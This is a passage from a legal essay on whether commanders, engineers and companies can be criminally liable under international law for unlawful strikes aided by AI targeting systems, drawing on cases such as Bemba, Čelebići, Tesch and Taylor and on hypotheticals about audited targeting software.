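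The majority's point about distance is strongest for criminal investigations, which are hard to run in another country during a war. Even on investigations, the trial judges could point to two of Bemba's own missions, which had worked on Central African territory at the height of the operation. Distance matters much less for training troops before they leave, issuing clear orders or dismissing an officer. A general can do all of these from a headquarters far from the fighting, which is where modern generals usually command. The judgment is therefore better authority for asking what a particular commander could do than for treating remote commanders leniently in general.

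### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

Article 28 makes a commander responsible for crimes committed "as a result of" her failure to exercise control properly. The ICTY's statute had no such words. In Blaškić, the defence argued that convicting a commander without proof of causation would amount to strict liability. The appeals judges replied that the prosecution need not prove causation in every case. The judges in Čelebići had already given the main reason, which is that a failure to punish comes after the crime and so cannot have caused it.

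For the same reason, Article 28 is hard to interpret. Suppose soldiers kill a family on Monday, and their commander hears of it on Tuesday and does nothing. If Article 28 requires that her inaction caused the killing, she is not guilty, even though it also expressly requires commanders to repress crimes or refer them to the authorities. The judges who sent Bemba to trial in 2009 resolved this by requiring a causal link only for a failure to prevent crimes, and by accepting that the failure need only have increased the risk of those crimes. The causal words could also refer to earlier lapses, such as poor training or lax discipline, that made Monday's killing more likely. The commander could then be guilty of failing to punish only if she had already failed to control her troops.

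Coco reports that it remains controversial how closely a commander's failures must be connected to the crimes, and that two of the three judges who acquitted Bemba acknowledged this in a separate opinion. The answer could have made a difference in his case. The appeals judges observed that the trial judges had not connected his failures to any of the specific crimes that remained in the case. For a rape at Mongoumba on 5 March 2003, the connection is fairly easy to make, because the soldiers would not have been there if Bemba had withdrawn them when he first considered it. For a rape in the capital, Bangui, around 30 October 2002, a few days after the operation began, a prosecutor would have to rely on something like poor training before the troops left. It would be difficult to show that better training would have stopped those particular men, but easier to show that the lack of it increased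 the risk.

### A share in the crime or a separate offence

The dispute over causation is partly about what a convicted commander is guilty of. If command responsibility is a mode of liability, Bemba's 2016 conviction made him guilty of murder and rape, and it seems fair to require some causal link between him and those crimes. If it is a separate offence of neglect, he was guilty of failing in his own duty, and no such link is needed.

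Article 28 supports the view that commanders share in their forces' crimes, since it makes them "criminally responsible for crimes" those forces commit. The ICTY was less consistent. The Čelebići trial judges called the doctrine a kind of vicarious responsibility, meaning liability for someone else's act. The appeal judges avoided that description because it might suggest guilt without fault. They said that commanders stand trial for their own failure to act.

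Meloni (2007) observes that treating a commander's failure as a separate offence can also substantially change the sentence, and gives the example of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica. In 2006 the ICTY's trial judges sentenced Orić to two years for failing to prevent murders and cruel treatment of prisoners, whereas Bemba received 18 years. Orić won his appeal in 2008.

Convicting a merely negligent commander of a separate offence is fairer than convicting them of their subordinates' crimes. The lawyers who objected to "negligent murder" in Blaškić had a good point, because calling someone a murderer for not setting up a reporting system exaggerates the wrong. But a separate offence is too mild for a general who knows that a massacre is coming and lets it happen. Germany's code has a lesser offence for negligent supervision, but it punishes a superior who knowingly lets subordinates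 commit a crime the same way it punishes the subordinates.

The separate-offence view also fits badly with the ruling on Kubura. If the wrong lies in the commander's own neglect, it should not matter much whether the killings took place before or after he took command. But the majority tied the duty to punish to crimes committed during his command. Coco suggests that a separate offence could develop into a broader duty to prevent certain crimes, which might extend to the use of AI, but thinks this would require significant changes to the doctrine.

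## Whether a commander can answer for a machine's error

Yamashita, Mucić, Blaškić and Bemba all stood trial for what people under their command had done. Lawyers disagree about whether software that does part of a subordinate's work can count as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. If it can, a commander who ignores signs that a system is selecting civilian homes as targets could be guilty even though everyone under her acted in good faith. Otherwise, the prosecutor has to find a person whose crime she failed to prevent or punish.

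### Software as a subordinate

The fullest argument for treating machines as subordinates concerns autonomous cyber weapons, programs that find and attack targets in computer networks on their own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, though not during an armed conflict. The worm searched for particular Siemens controllers, made the centrifuges spin too fast and showed the plant's staff false readings. Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm's operators could not communicate with it once it was inside.

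Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a soldier counts as a subordinate because he works within a system of orders, training, supervision and correction. He also makes some decisions on his own. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, except that the commander controls it by technical means. Most of the signs of effective control that the judges listed at Bemba's trial therefore apply to it. A commander can give the weapon orders, confine it to certain networks or hours, monitor it, and replace or withdraw it.

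A commander's control over a weapon depends on its design. If she can watch the weapon in real time and abort its mission, she has effective control. If she cannot communicate with it after release, her control is doubtful, and a prosecutor would have to prove that she had it. She has no control over a weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command.

Scharf and Bazzy apply the idea to decision-support systems, which they call "digital subordinates". They start from a commander's duties to train her forces, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training means designing, testing and updating it to comply with humanitarian law, and stepping in means monitoring it and being able to halt it. Nobody can discipline a program, so they would apply that duty to the people responsible for it. The approach would appeal to prosecutors because Article 28 holds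 military commanders to a "should have known" standard, though Scharf and Bazzy admit that this is hard to apply when a system's workings are opaque.

### The objection that a machine commits no crime

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that effective control means control over people, whereas a weapon is a tool. Several items on the Bemba list, such as promoting and disciplining troops or sharing their ideology, make no sense for a machine. Others, such as replacing or withdrawing it, apply to every weapon, including missiles, which are not considered subordinates. Military training also relies on common sense and a basic morality that a weapon lacks.

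Spadaro adds that a commander can neither punish a weapon nor refer its case to a prosecutor. Since effective control is the material ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that the relationship the doctrine requires does not exist. This inference is open to doubt, because courts define effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, and a commander who can shut a weapon down can prevent its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore have a respectable argument on the element of control, at least for closely supervised weapons. Spadaro's comparison with ordinary weapons is more persuasive, because if anything a commander can direct and recall is a subordinate, the category has almost no limit.

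The underlying crime is a harder problem for Buchan and Tsagourias. Spadaro and Coco both hold that a machine cannot commit one, because it cannot form the intent that the crime of attacking civilians requires. Buchan and Tsagourias respond with an argument about excuses, which Spadaro describes but rejects. Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification, such as self-defence, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, which leaves the act unlawful but relieves the person who did it of criminal responsibility. Meloni has argued that a superior can still be liable for failing to prevent a crime by a subordinate who has an excuse. If so, Buchan and Tsagourias reason, an unlawful act is enough to make the superior liable, even if the subordinate is not guilty.

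Spadaro objects that excuses are exceptional, while a machine never has a guilty mind. A machine also lacks the intent that an excused person can have. A child soldier who shoots a prisoner may be too young to punish, but he usually means to kill, and that intent is part of what makes the shooting a crime.

The argument from excuses is even weaker for decision-support systems such as Lavender, which produced names and scores. An autonomous weapon at least carries out an attack. Even if a court treated Lavender as a person, Lavender would only have recommended targets, which is a different act from attacking them.

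Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect. That makes the missing guilty mind look less important, but a crime is still required. In the judgment they rely on, in the case of the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović, the ICTY wrote that a commander bears responsibility "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates". Legislators could drop that condition and punish the neglect alone, but judges who did so would be changing the law.

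### Developers and buyers as commanders

Scharf and Bazzy would also count more people as commanders. They argue that when software filters targets, much of the real discretion moves to the people who choose its training data and set its thresholds. They describe developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. One of their examples is a developer who trains a model mainly on images of people of colour because he believes they are more likely to be terrorists.

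Buchan and Tsagourias write that a programmer inside the chain of command normally does not decide when to use the weapon, what it should attack or when to withdraw it. They would treat an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, for example if he fixed in advance how the weapon would behave and the commander relied on his work without question.

Their caution fits the case law better. The ICTY upheld Delalić's acquittal because influence over the perpetrators was not enough, and most developers have only influence. A procurement officer can refuse to buy a system, but she cannot order an analyst to stop approving its recommendations. A civilian engineer would also normally come under Article 28's more lenient test for civilian superiors, so calling him a commander would give prosecutors little of the advantage that makes the idea attractive.

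### How people judge a commander who sends a machine

Oimann and Salatino (2025), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, treat the dispute as an ethical question and weigh it using psychological research. People readily treat machines as members of a team. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their PackBot robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned the ones they lost. Oimann and Salatino also cite an experiment by Kneer and Christen, who presented Sparrow's case of the autonomous aircraft to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. The Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether the pilot was a human or a robot, while the Germans and Americans held the commander more responsible when the pilot was a robot.

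However, participants in all three countries blamed the robot's commander less than they blamed a human pilot who did the same thing as the robot. They were also willing to blame the robot. It seems that when a machine replaces a human pilot, people do not assign all of the pilot's responsibility to the commander.

The other drawback of extending the doctrine to machines is that it might place responsibility on commanders who don't feel it. Psychologists study the "sense of agency", the feeling of being the author of one's actions, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter when the action was voluntary. In hierarchies, both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out have a weaker sense of agency.

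Oimann and Salatino see this as a reason for caution but not for rejecting the idea, since the law already holds commanders responsible for human troops whether or not the commanders feel responsible. Their conclusion about blame is sensible, but it does not solve the problem of the missing crime, because people's willingness to blame a robot is not evidence that the robot intended anything. The findings may be more useful to armies. If officers in a hierarchy tend to feel less responsible, it makes sense to require a named officer to sign off on each system's error rate.

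### Answering for the people who use the system

A court can use the existing doctrine of command responsibility to convict a commander whose human subordinates use AI to commit crimes. Spadaro and Coco both accept this, and the doctrine covers military programmers as well as operators. If an analyst knowingly marks a family's home as a weapons store, the software is only his means of getting the home bombed. A superior who knew what the analyst was doing and let him continue would be in much the same position as Mucić at Čelebići.

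This route applies only if the analyst committed a crime. If he honestly believed the software, he probably did not, in which case his commander is not liable under Article 28, however badly she ran the unit. Coco also points out that machine-learning systems can behave in new ways, and that it is unclear whether "should have known" requires a superior to foresee every malfunction or only those that a reasonable officer would expect.

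### A commander, an audit and a civilian home

Suppose a colonel commands ten analysts. Each day their software flags 600 buildings as weapons stores, and each analyst reviews 60 of them for one minute each. Auditors check 200 recently flagged buildings against reports from the ground and find that 60 were civilian homes, of which the analysts had rejected only 12. The auditors recommend spending ten minutes on each building. The colonel reads their report and changes nothing. A week later, an analyst approves a house because the software flagged it, another officer orders a strike relying on that approval, and the strike kills a family.

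The colonel has effective control over the analyst because she assigns his work, sets the time he spends on it and can remove him. A court would not need to decide whether she also controls the software in the legal sense.

Her knowledge is harder to assess. A court would first have to establish what she learned from the audit, because "false-positive rate" can mean two things. Strictly, it is the share of civilian buildings that the software wrongly flags, but people also use it for the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a city contains 100,000 civilian buildings and 500 weapons stores, and the software flags 1 percent of the civilian buildings and 90 percent of the weapons stores. That makes 1,000 wrong flags and 450 correct ones, so 69 percent of its recommendations are wrong. An officer who read only that the rate was 1 percent might honestly think the system was excellent. The colonel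 does not have that excuse, because her auditors reported that 30 percent of the recommendations were wrong.

But the audit warned her of mistakes, and Article 28 applies only if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing or about to commit *crimes*. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that, under the Blaškić judgment, knowing what an autonomous cyber weapon could do is not the same as having information about offences. They add that the ICC's standard is broader, but that a system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before it does harm. The colonel's audit is better evidence than general knowledge of the system's capabilities, because it describes what had already gone wrong in her own unit. It should at least have prompted her to ask why the analysts had missed 48 homes.

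She clearly failed to take adequate measures. An analyst spending ten minutes on each of the sixty buildings would have needed ten hours, which is a long but possible shift. She could also have reduced the number of recommendations.

The analyst honestly believed that the house was a weapons store, so under the Rome Statute he is not guilty of attacking civilians. If the officer who ordered the strike believed it too, neither of them committed a crime, and the colonel is not guilty under Article 28, which requires a crime by a subordinate. She might be guilty on Scharf and Bazzy's theory, which treats the AI system as her subordinate, since she knew that it was failing and left it in use. In a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt, a prosecutor would do better to charge her with directing the attack herself, which does not require a subordinate's crime.

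### Changing one fact at a time

If there had been no audit, the colonel would probably have had no reason to know under the ICTY's test, but ICC judges could ask whether a careful commander in charge of 600 recommendations a day would have ordered an audit. Either way, the colonel would not be convicted, because the analyst's mistake would still be honest.

Now suppose that the auditors reported to the colonel's predecessor, and she took command three days before the strike. Their report is in the unit's files, which may be enough to put her on notice under Čelebići, where information only had to be available to the commander. She could argue that she had no time to act on it. The strength of that argument would depend on the measure, since one order can lengthen the reviews but retraining the software may take months. Under the ICTY's ruling on Kubura, she would not be liable as a commander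 for crimes committed before she arrived.

A commander may also inherit a system from outside her army. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australian commanders must exercise command responsibility for AI recommendations from systems they did not build. They answer to Australian law, whatever targeting standard a coalition partner uses. But a commander can act only on what she can find out. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, an American military lawyer, considers a commander who relied on a superior's inaccurate assessment of a weapon. Responsibility may rest with the superior, unless the commander should have known about the weapon's limitations herself.

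The result can change if the analyst is reckless. Suppose he notices toys in the yard, thinks the house may well be a family's home, and approves it as a target anyway because he is behind on his quota. Under the ICTY's standard, he has probably committed the crime of attacking civilians. If the audit also reported that analysts were ignoring visible signs of family life, the colonel had reason to know about such conduct and could be convicted for failing to stop it. At the ICC, recklessness would probably not be enough to make the analyst's approval a crime, so the colonel could not be convicted for failing to stop it.

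Finally, suppose the analyst knows the house is a home and approves it as a target out of hatred. Any court would call that a crime, but an audit of the software's mistakes gives the colonel little warning that he might commit it. She would be liable if she had some other warning, or if she learned what he had done and failed to punish or report him.

| Facts | Crime by the analyst | What the colonel knew or should have known | Her likely liability as a superior |
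|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, honest analyst | None | Mistakes were common | Not guilty |
| No audit, honest analyst | None | ICTY: no notice. ICC: perhaps should have investigated | Not guilty |
| Inherited system, honest analyst | None | The audit was in her files | Not guilty |
| Audit, reckless analyst | ICTY: probably. ICC: probably not | Analysts were passing over signs of family life, if the audit said so | ICTY: could be guilty. ICC: probably not guilty |
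| Audit, analyst who means to kill civilians | Attacking civilians | Little warning before the strike | Guilty if she had another warning, or later failed to punish or report him |

An audit gives a commander the clearest warning of honest mistakes, for which Article 28 does not hold her responsible, and the least warning of deliberate crimes, for which it can. A recklessness standard matters so much to this part of the law because it covers the cases in between.

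### What measures a court might expect

The judges who acquitted Bemba warned against faulting a commander in hindsight for not taking measures that she could not have taken. A court would therefore have to ask what the commander could have done with the powers, staff and time she had.

Testing comes first because the other measures depend on knowing how the system fails. Miller argues that commanders must understand how reliably a weapon identifies targets and how often it has mistaken civilian objects for military ones in tests. The colonel could learn little from desert tests about how the system would perform in a city, and she would need new test results after a software update.

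She could then restrict the system's use. Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that is slightly worse than a human at telling tanks from civilian vehicles. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns and to times when traffic is light, put up roadblocks, and mark hospitals as places it must not attack. She should also decide in advance whether it keeps attacking if the enemy jams its communications. With decision-support software, she might similarly exclude the districts or types of building where the auditors found most of the errors.

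Raising the score at which the software flags a building usually removes some civilian homes from the list, but also some real weapons stores. The colonel may not control this setting. If an office above her does, sending it the audit and asking for a change might be a reasonable measure.

Longer reviews help only if analysts can check the system's score against recent images and records of schools and shelters. Suspending the system is the most drastic measure. A court would have most reason to expect it when many recommendations are wrong, analysts are not catching the errors and the targets can wait. It would be harder to demand while the commander's own forces are under attack.

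A commander should have a suspicious strike investigated. Miller agrees with Heller that an unforeseeable first malfunction may be an accident rather than a violation, but argues that a commander who keeps using the weapon without investigating could be criminally liable. If experts cannot explain the error, the commander may have to severely restrict the weapon's use or stop using it.

Miller describes a commander's duties well, but he moves rather quickly from a breach of those duties to criminal guilt. A second wrong strike is more foreseeable than the first, and a commander who then orders a third may be reckless. But if she is charged only as a superior, a subordinate must still have committed a crime. Miller also says only the first error can be truly unforeseeable, which is doubtful for a system that fails in a new way after an update.

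### The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant

On 21 November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Most of the allegations are that they were co-perpetrators of crimes including murder, persecution and starvation as a method of warfare. One is that, as civilian superiors, they failed to prevent or punish attacks that their subordinates intentionally directed against civilians in Gaza. The court did not publish the warrants in full. Its announcement said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two such attacks, but did not identify them or mention AI. Israel rejects the accusations and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

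Bo writes in *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) that the case could still bring AI targeting before the ICC for the first time, though she calls this speculative until the charges are public. To decide whether Netanyahu and Gallant are responsible as superiors, judges would have to determine whether their subordinates committed the crime of attacking civilians. If software proposed the targets, judges might need evidence of how accurate it was and how well officers understood its output. Bo notes that the ICC has treated some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, so the inquiry could also cover strikes whose planners did not set out to kill civilians.

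The judges would not have to decide whether software can be a subordinate, because Israeli officers approved the targets. Bo stresses that command responsibility requires those officers to have committed a crime in all its elements. She asks whether knowing of a 10 percent error rate amounts to accepting that civilians will be attacked, and suggests that someone who knew the rate could hardly claim not to know that some targets might be civilians. That argument is more convincing for the target list as a whole than for a single strike.

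A prosecutor would also have to prove that the two men knew of crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. A briefing on Lavender's error rate would mainly have indicated mistakes rather than crimes. A report that officers were approving targets they believed to be civilians would be much stronger evidence, but no such report to either man is publicly known. Bo also asks whether leaders who pressed for more targets might be responsible more directly than as superiors, which would depend on what they knew the pressure would lead to.

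In April 2025, ICC appeals judges sent Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction back to the pre-trial judges for a new decision. In July the pre-trial judges refused to withdraw the warrants while that decision was pending. At the end of 2025 the warrants were still in force, neither man was in custody and the judges had not confirmed any charges. Until the prosecution identifies the two attacks, the public cannot tell whether the Gospel or Lavender had any part in them.

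## When engineers and companies become accomplices to unlawful strikes

Command responsibility rarely reaches the people who make an army's software, because a private engineer or executive has no power to discipline soldiers. Prosecutors would more naturally charge them with aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. Courts have convicted suppliers of poison gas, chemicals and ammunition on this basis, beginning in 1946. No international court has yet tried anyone for supplying targeting software, but lawyers have begun to consider the possibility. For example, *Contemporary accomplices?*, an ICRC blog post of 29 October 2026, discusses the potential liability of AI targeting providers under the Rome Statute.

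### What the prosecution must prove

A person can be an accomplice only if someone else committed a crime, so an engineer whose software leads soldiers acting in good faith to bomb a shelter is not an accomplice. Likewise, no supplier could be an accomplice to the Minab strike unless a member of the American military committed a crime there. The ICTY's appeals judges held in 2004, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, that the prosecution doesn't have to convict the perpetrator or even identify him. But it must prove that the crime took place, including the perpetrator's state of mind.

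The help must also have had a substantial effect on the crime. Coco notes that the help can be given far from the crime and long before it, and that the helper and the perpetrator need not have agreed on anything. Under the ICTY's Blaškić judgment, the prosecution does not have to show that the crime would not have happened without the help. An engineer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that the army would have hired someone else, though that argument might work if she were charged with co-perpetration. The amount of help the ICC requires is less clear.

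The accused must also have had a guilty state of mind, which customary law and the Rome Statute define differently. Under customary law, knowledge is enough. The ICTY's appeals judges held in Tadić that the helper must be aware of the essential elements of the crime. In Blaškić they added that he need not know exactly which crime will be committed, as long as he knows that one of several probably will be and one of them is. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute instead requires that he act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In 2016 ICC trial judges applied those words to Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates, who were on trial for bribing witnesses in his earlier case. They held that a helper must aim to facilitate the offence, not merely know that he is doing so.

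The purpose requirement applies to the act of helping. Coco points out that the helper does not have to share every intention of the person he helps, so someone who assists a genocide need only know that the killers intend to destroy a group. The requirement still protects many commercial suppliers. A sales manager who sells software only for the commission, knowing that a unit will use it to bomb shelters, is guilty under customary law, but at the ICC she could argue that her purpose was to earn the commission rather than to help the unit commit the crime.

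A court might not believe her. Judges infer purpose from conduct, and a supplier who adapts a product to make a crime easier can hardly claim to be indifferent to the crime. The legal scholar Fareed Mohd Hassan and a colleague conclude that Article 25(3)(c) provides a solution even for crimes involving autonomous weapons. That seems too optimistic about ordinary suppliers, who sell the same product on the same terms to everyone. Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, is more careful about European companies that armed the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Yemen. She calls the companies "arguably" complicit, but treats the guilt of their officials under the Rome Statute as a separate question.

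### The men who sold Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that sold Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide used against lice and other vermin. He testified that the firm had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe (The National Archives, *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*). That area included Auschwitz, where the SS used Zyklon B to murder people. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn.

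*The Zyklon B Case* (1947) is the UN War Crimes Commission's official law report of the trial. Nobody seriously disputed that the gas had killed prisoners or that the firm had supplied it, so the main question at trial was what the three men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in the firm's files in which Tesch proposed to German officers that they kill people with the gas, the way one kills vermin. The bookkeeper said he had made a note of it but burned the note, and Tesch denied everything. A secretary testified that Tesch had told her in 1942 that the gas was being used on human beings. The court sentenced Tesch to death.

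The court also sentenced Weinbacher to death, although no letter or conversation directly showed that he knew. He ran the firm during Tesch's frequent travels, and the court could infer his knowledge from his position and from what others in the office knew. The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised it on the law, had said that there was no evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the deliveries, and that without that ability his knowledge could not make him guilty.

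Two years later, an American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result on similar facts. Three directors of the chemical company IG Farben sat on a supervisory committee of Degesch, which controlled the distribution of Zyklon B. The judges acquitted them on this charge, reasoning that crowded camps really needed insecticide, so large shipments did not prove that the directors knew of the murders. The two cases can be reconciled, because Weinbacher handled the business day to day and the directors did not. But they also show how much depends on a court's willingness to infer knowledge. Executives of a large cloud company would argue that they resemble the directors, since they oversee thousands of contracts and read few of them.

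### Van Anraat and Taylor

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile printers use this chemical, but it is also the main ingredient of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Iraq's own Kurds, most notoriously at Halabja in 1988. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles. Dutch courts did not believe him and convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court set his sentence at sixteen and a half years. The courts did not convict him of complicity in genocide, because the evidence did not show that he knew of an intent to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier can therefore be guilty of complicity in one crime but not another, even if the same delivery contributed to both.

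While Charles Taylor was president of Liberia, he supplied arms and ammunition to rebels who were murdering, raping and mutilating civilians in neighbouring Sierra Leone, and he received diamonds from them. In 2012 the Special Court for Sierra Leone, set up by the United Nations and Sierra Leone, convicted him and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. The rebels had other sources of ammunition, but Taylor's deliveries were used in important offensives. The judges found that he had known of the atrocities since becoming president in August 1997, partly from reports by governments in the region and the press, and he kept supplying the rebels afterwards.

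In each case, the product had a lawful use. The gas killed lice, the chemical could print cloth, and rebels can fire ammunition at soldiers. If a software company's executives knew about an unlawful use of its product, the product's lawful uses would be little defense on their own.

### Specific direction

For a short time, knowledge alone seemed not to be enough for liability even in customary law. Momčilo Perišić headed the Yugoslav army's general staff during much of the war in Bosnia. He supplied the Bosnian Serb army with ammunition and officers while it shelled Sarajevo and, in July 1995, murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In 2011 the ICTY sentenced him to 27 years in prison. On 28 February 2013 its appeals judges acquitted him by a majority.

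The judges in Perišić's case held that when a supplier is far from the crimes, the prosecution must prove that he *specifically directed* his help towards them. Perišić had helped an army fight a war, and the judges did not regard everything that army did as criminal. The weapons could also serve its lawful operations, and his knowledge that some of its soldiers were committing crimes did not show that he had directed his help towards those crimes.

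Other judges soon rejected the specific direction requirement. Taylor's lawyers relied on it in his appeal, but in September 2013 the Special Court's appeals judges found no such requirement in customary law and upheld his conviction. In January 2014 a differently composed bench of ICTY appeals judges ruled in the case of Nikola Šainović, a former Yugoslav deputy prime minister, and others convicted over the expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. After reviewing national laws and postwar trials, including Tesch's, the majority "unequivocally" rejected the approach in Perišić. Perišić's acquittal stood, but the ICTY later ordered a retrial of two Serbian security officials partly because the trial judges had required specific direction.

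The Perišić judgment has some merit, because almost every army at war commits some crimes. If knowing this were enough for liability, a minister who arms an ally defending itself against invasion could be a war criminal. But the other two elements already deal with much of this worry. The minister must have contributed substantially to a particular crime, and must have known that this army would probably commit that kind of crime, not just that wars involve crimes. The judgment's specific direction requirement would also have given Tesch an argument, because much of the gas he sold was used to kill lice.

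Contractors who supply an army at war will still argue, as Perišić did, that they were helping the war effort. The argument has lost most of its force as a rule of customary law, but at the ICC it can serve as evidence about their purpose, which may matter just as much.

### Contributing to a group's crime

Article 25(3)(d) lets ICC prosecutors avoid the purpose requirement. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or merely know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes.

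Someone who lacks the purpose required by the Statute's provision on helpers can still be guilty under the next provision. This is because a group planning a crime is more dangerous than an individual, so the drafters could reasonably demand more of the people who deal with it. To use the second provision, however, the prosecution must prove that there was such a group.

Judges have also tried to keep the provision from applying too broadly. In 2011 the ICC declined to send Callixte Mbarushimana, an official of a Rwandan rebel movement, to trial. The judges required a significant contribution, because otherwise every landlord, grocer and utility company that served a criminal group might be guilty. Supplying an army with a target list would meet that requirement, unlike supplying it with electricity or ordinary email.

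The case against Germain Katanga shows how all this can be proved. Weapons for the attack on the village of Bogoro came through his base at Aveba, and he had them distributed to the militia. The judges found that the fighters shared a purpose that included killing the village's civilians, who were mostly ethnic Hema, and that Katanga knew this. The village also contained an enemy military camp, so the weapons had a lawful target as well. The court required a contribution to the crimes themselves, not merely to the militia's general activities. In 2014 it convicted him by two votes to one and sentenced him to 12 years.

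Scharf and Bazzy would use the Katanga judgment to hold developers liable if they merely accept a substantial risk of unlawful harm. But Katanga knew that men he was arming planned to kill villagers, and a programmer does not learn of anyone's plan by knowing that her model is wrong one time in ten.

### Who in a company would stand trial

The ICC has no jurisdiction over companies, so the defendants would have to be individuals. *Of Code and Consequence*, an article about AI and incitement to genocide, recounts how a proposal to give the court jurisdiction over companies failed during the negotiation of the Rome Statute. Some delegations objected that their legal systems did not recognise the criminal liability of companies, and others thought it incompatible with the idea of the court. A prosecutor would therefore have to find a single person who both helped with the unlawful strikes and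 knew about them.

Individual responsibility is difficult to establish in software companies. In a 2022 study published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Bo and colleagues note that different teams and producers may build parts of a weapon at different times and for different purposes. The designers, the programmers and the people who label training images may never meet. Commanders can also change a system's settings after delivery, which blurs the line between developing it and using it. Bo and colleagues nevertheless consider participation in another person's crime a better fit for developers than committing the crime themselves, since developers usually work far from the attack.

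In many companies, one person would know about a crime and another would have the power to stop helping. An engineer stationed with a military unit might hear officers joke about bombing homes, while the executive who can end the contract sees only a quarterly sales report. A court cannot convict the company by combining the engineer's knowledge with the executive's power. But an engineer who adjusts the software herself makes her own contribution, whether or not she can cancel the contract, so she is not necessarily in the same position as Drosihn, who could not affect the deliveries. If she emails the executive about what she heard, the executive becomes more exposed to liability, and that email could be the most important document in the case.

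### General services and tools built for targeting

Companies sell armies very different products and services. *When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, covers Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government (Project Nimbus), Microsoft's work for the Israeli military and Palantir's part in Maven. A cloud service stores and processes whatever a customer puts in it, and a language model can summarise intelligence reports or draft everyday letters, whereas a targeting platform is built to turn data into targets.

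Whether a company supplies a targeting platform or general cloud computing affects what it knows more than how much it contributes to a strike. The maker of a targeting platform knows from the start that people will die because of its output, but it may expect the platform to be used only to kill enemy fighters, which is lawful. A cloud provider may not know that an army uses its servers for targeting, but those servers can still contribute a great deal to a strike. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a talk in which an Israeli colonel said that the military's own servers had become overloaded during the ground invasion of Gaza and that it had turned to commercial clouds. If a unit could not have run its targeting software at that pace without rented servers, the rental might well count as a substantial contribution to any crimes that followed.

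Language models fall somewhere between general-purpose products and targeting tools. Their makers train them for general use and may see little of what users type on a classified network. But a company that adapts a model for a military intelligence unit, tests it on target selection and sends staff to improve the results has in effect built a targeting tool. A court should consider that work rather than how the product is labelled.

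Suppliers may also know about faults that the army does not. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns that states may trust companies too much to deliver AI that complies with humanitarian law, although choices about training data and the classification of objects affect whether an army can use a system lawfully. Suppose a company's tests show that its software mistakes three in ten shelters for barracks, and an executive hides this to win the contract. Soldiers who believe the company's claims commit no crime when they bomb a shelter, so the executive is not an accomplice. He is not an indirect perpetrator either, unless he intended civilians to be attacked, though he might face charges of fraud or manslaughter under national law. In a court that punishes recklessness, he would be easier to convict if he told the officers about the fault and they bombed the flagged buildings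 anyway, not caring who was inside. They might then have committed a crime that he knowingly assisted.

### A single sale and a continuing service

The SS used up Zyklon B and needed more, so each delivery was a new act that a court could judge by what Tesch knew on that day. In this respect, supplying modern military software is more like supplying the gas than selling a rifle, since a rifle's seller does nothing further when the buyer fires it. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) says many AI products will probably need constant monitoring, updates and refinement by their suppliers during use. It adds that some militaries lack the technical knowledge to manage the systems alone and will rely on the suppliers' advice.

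An executive who signed a contract in good faith before a war does not become guilty just because the buyer later commits crimes. Renewing the contract two years later, after reading credible evidence of those crimes, is a separate decision, and so is providing each update. The prosecution must still connect that later help to a crime committed after it, because help given after a strike can count as help with that strike only if the supplier promised it beforehand.

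A supplier, like a commander, does not have notice of crimes merely because it knows that software makes mistakes. The ICC's warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant gave companies that serve the Israeli military more notice than that, but not notice that their products had contributed to a crime. Any executive could learn from the warrants that judges had found grounds to suspect Israel's leaders of serious crimes. But the court did not identify the two attacks on civilians it referred to, so a company could not tell from the warrants whether its product had been involved, though it could have asked its customer.

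The table below assumes that officers are deliberately bombing shelters and that their software helps them find the shelters. Under Article 25(3)(d), the officers must also share a common purpose, and the contribution must be significant.

| What the supplier does | Customary law | Article 25(3)(c) | Article 25(3)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a targeting tool before the crimes, suspects nothing and provides no further service | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
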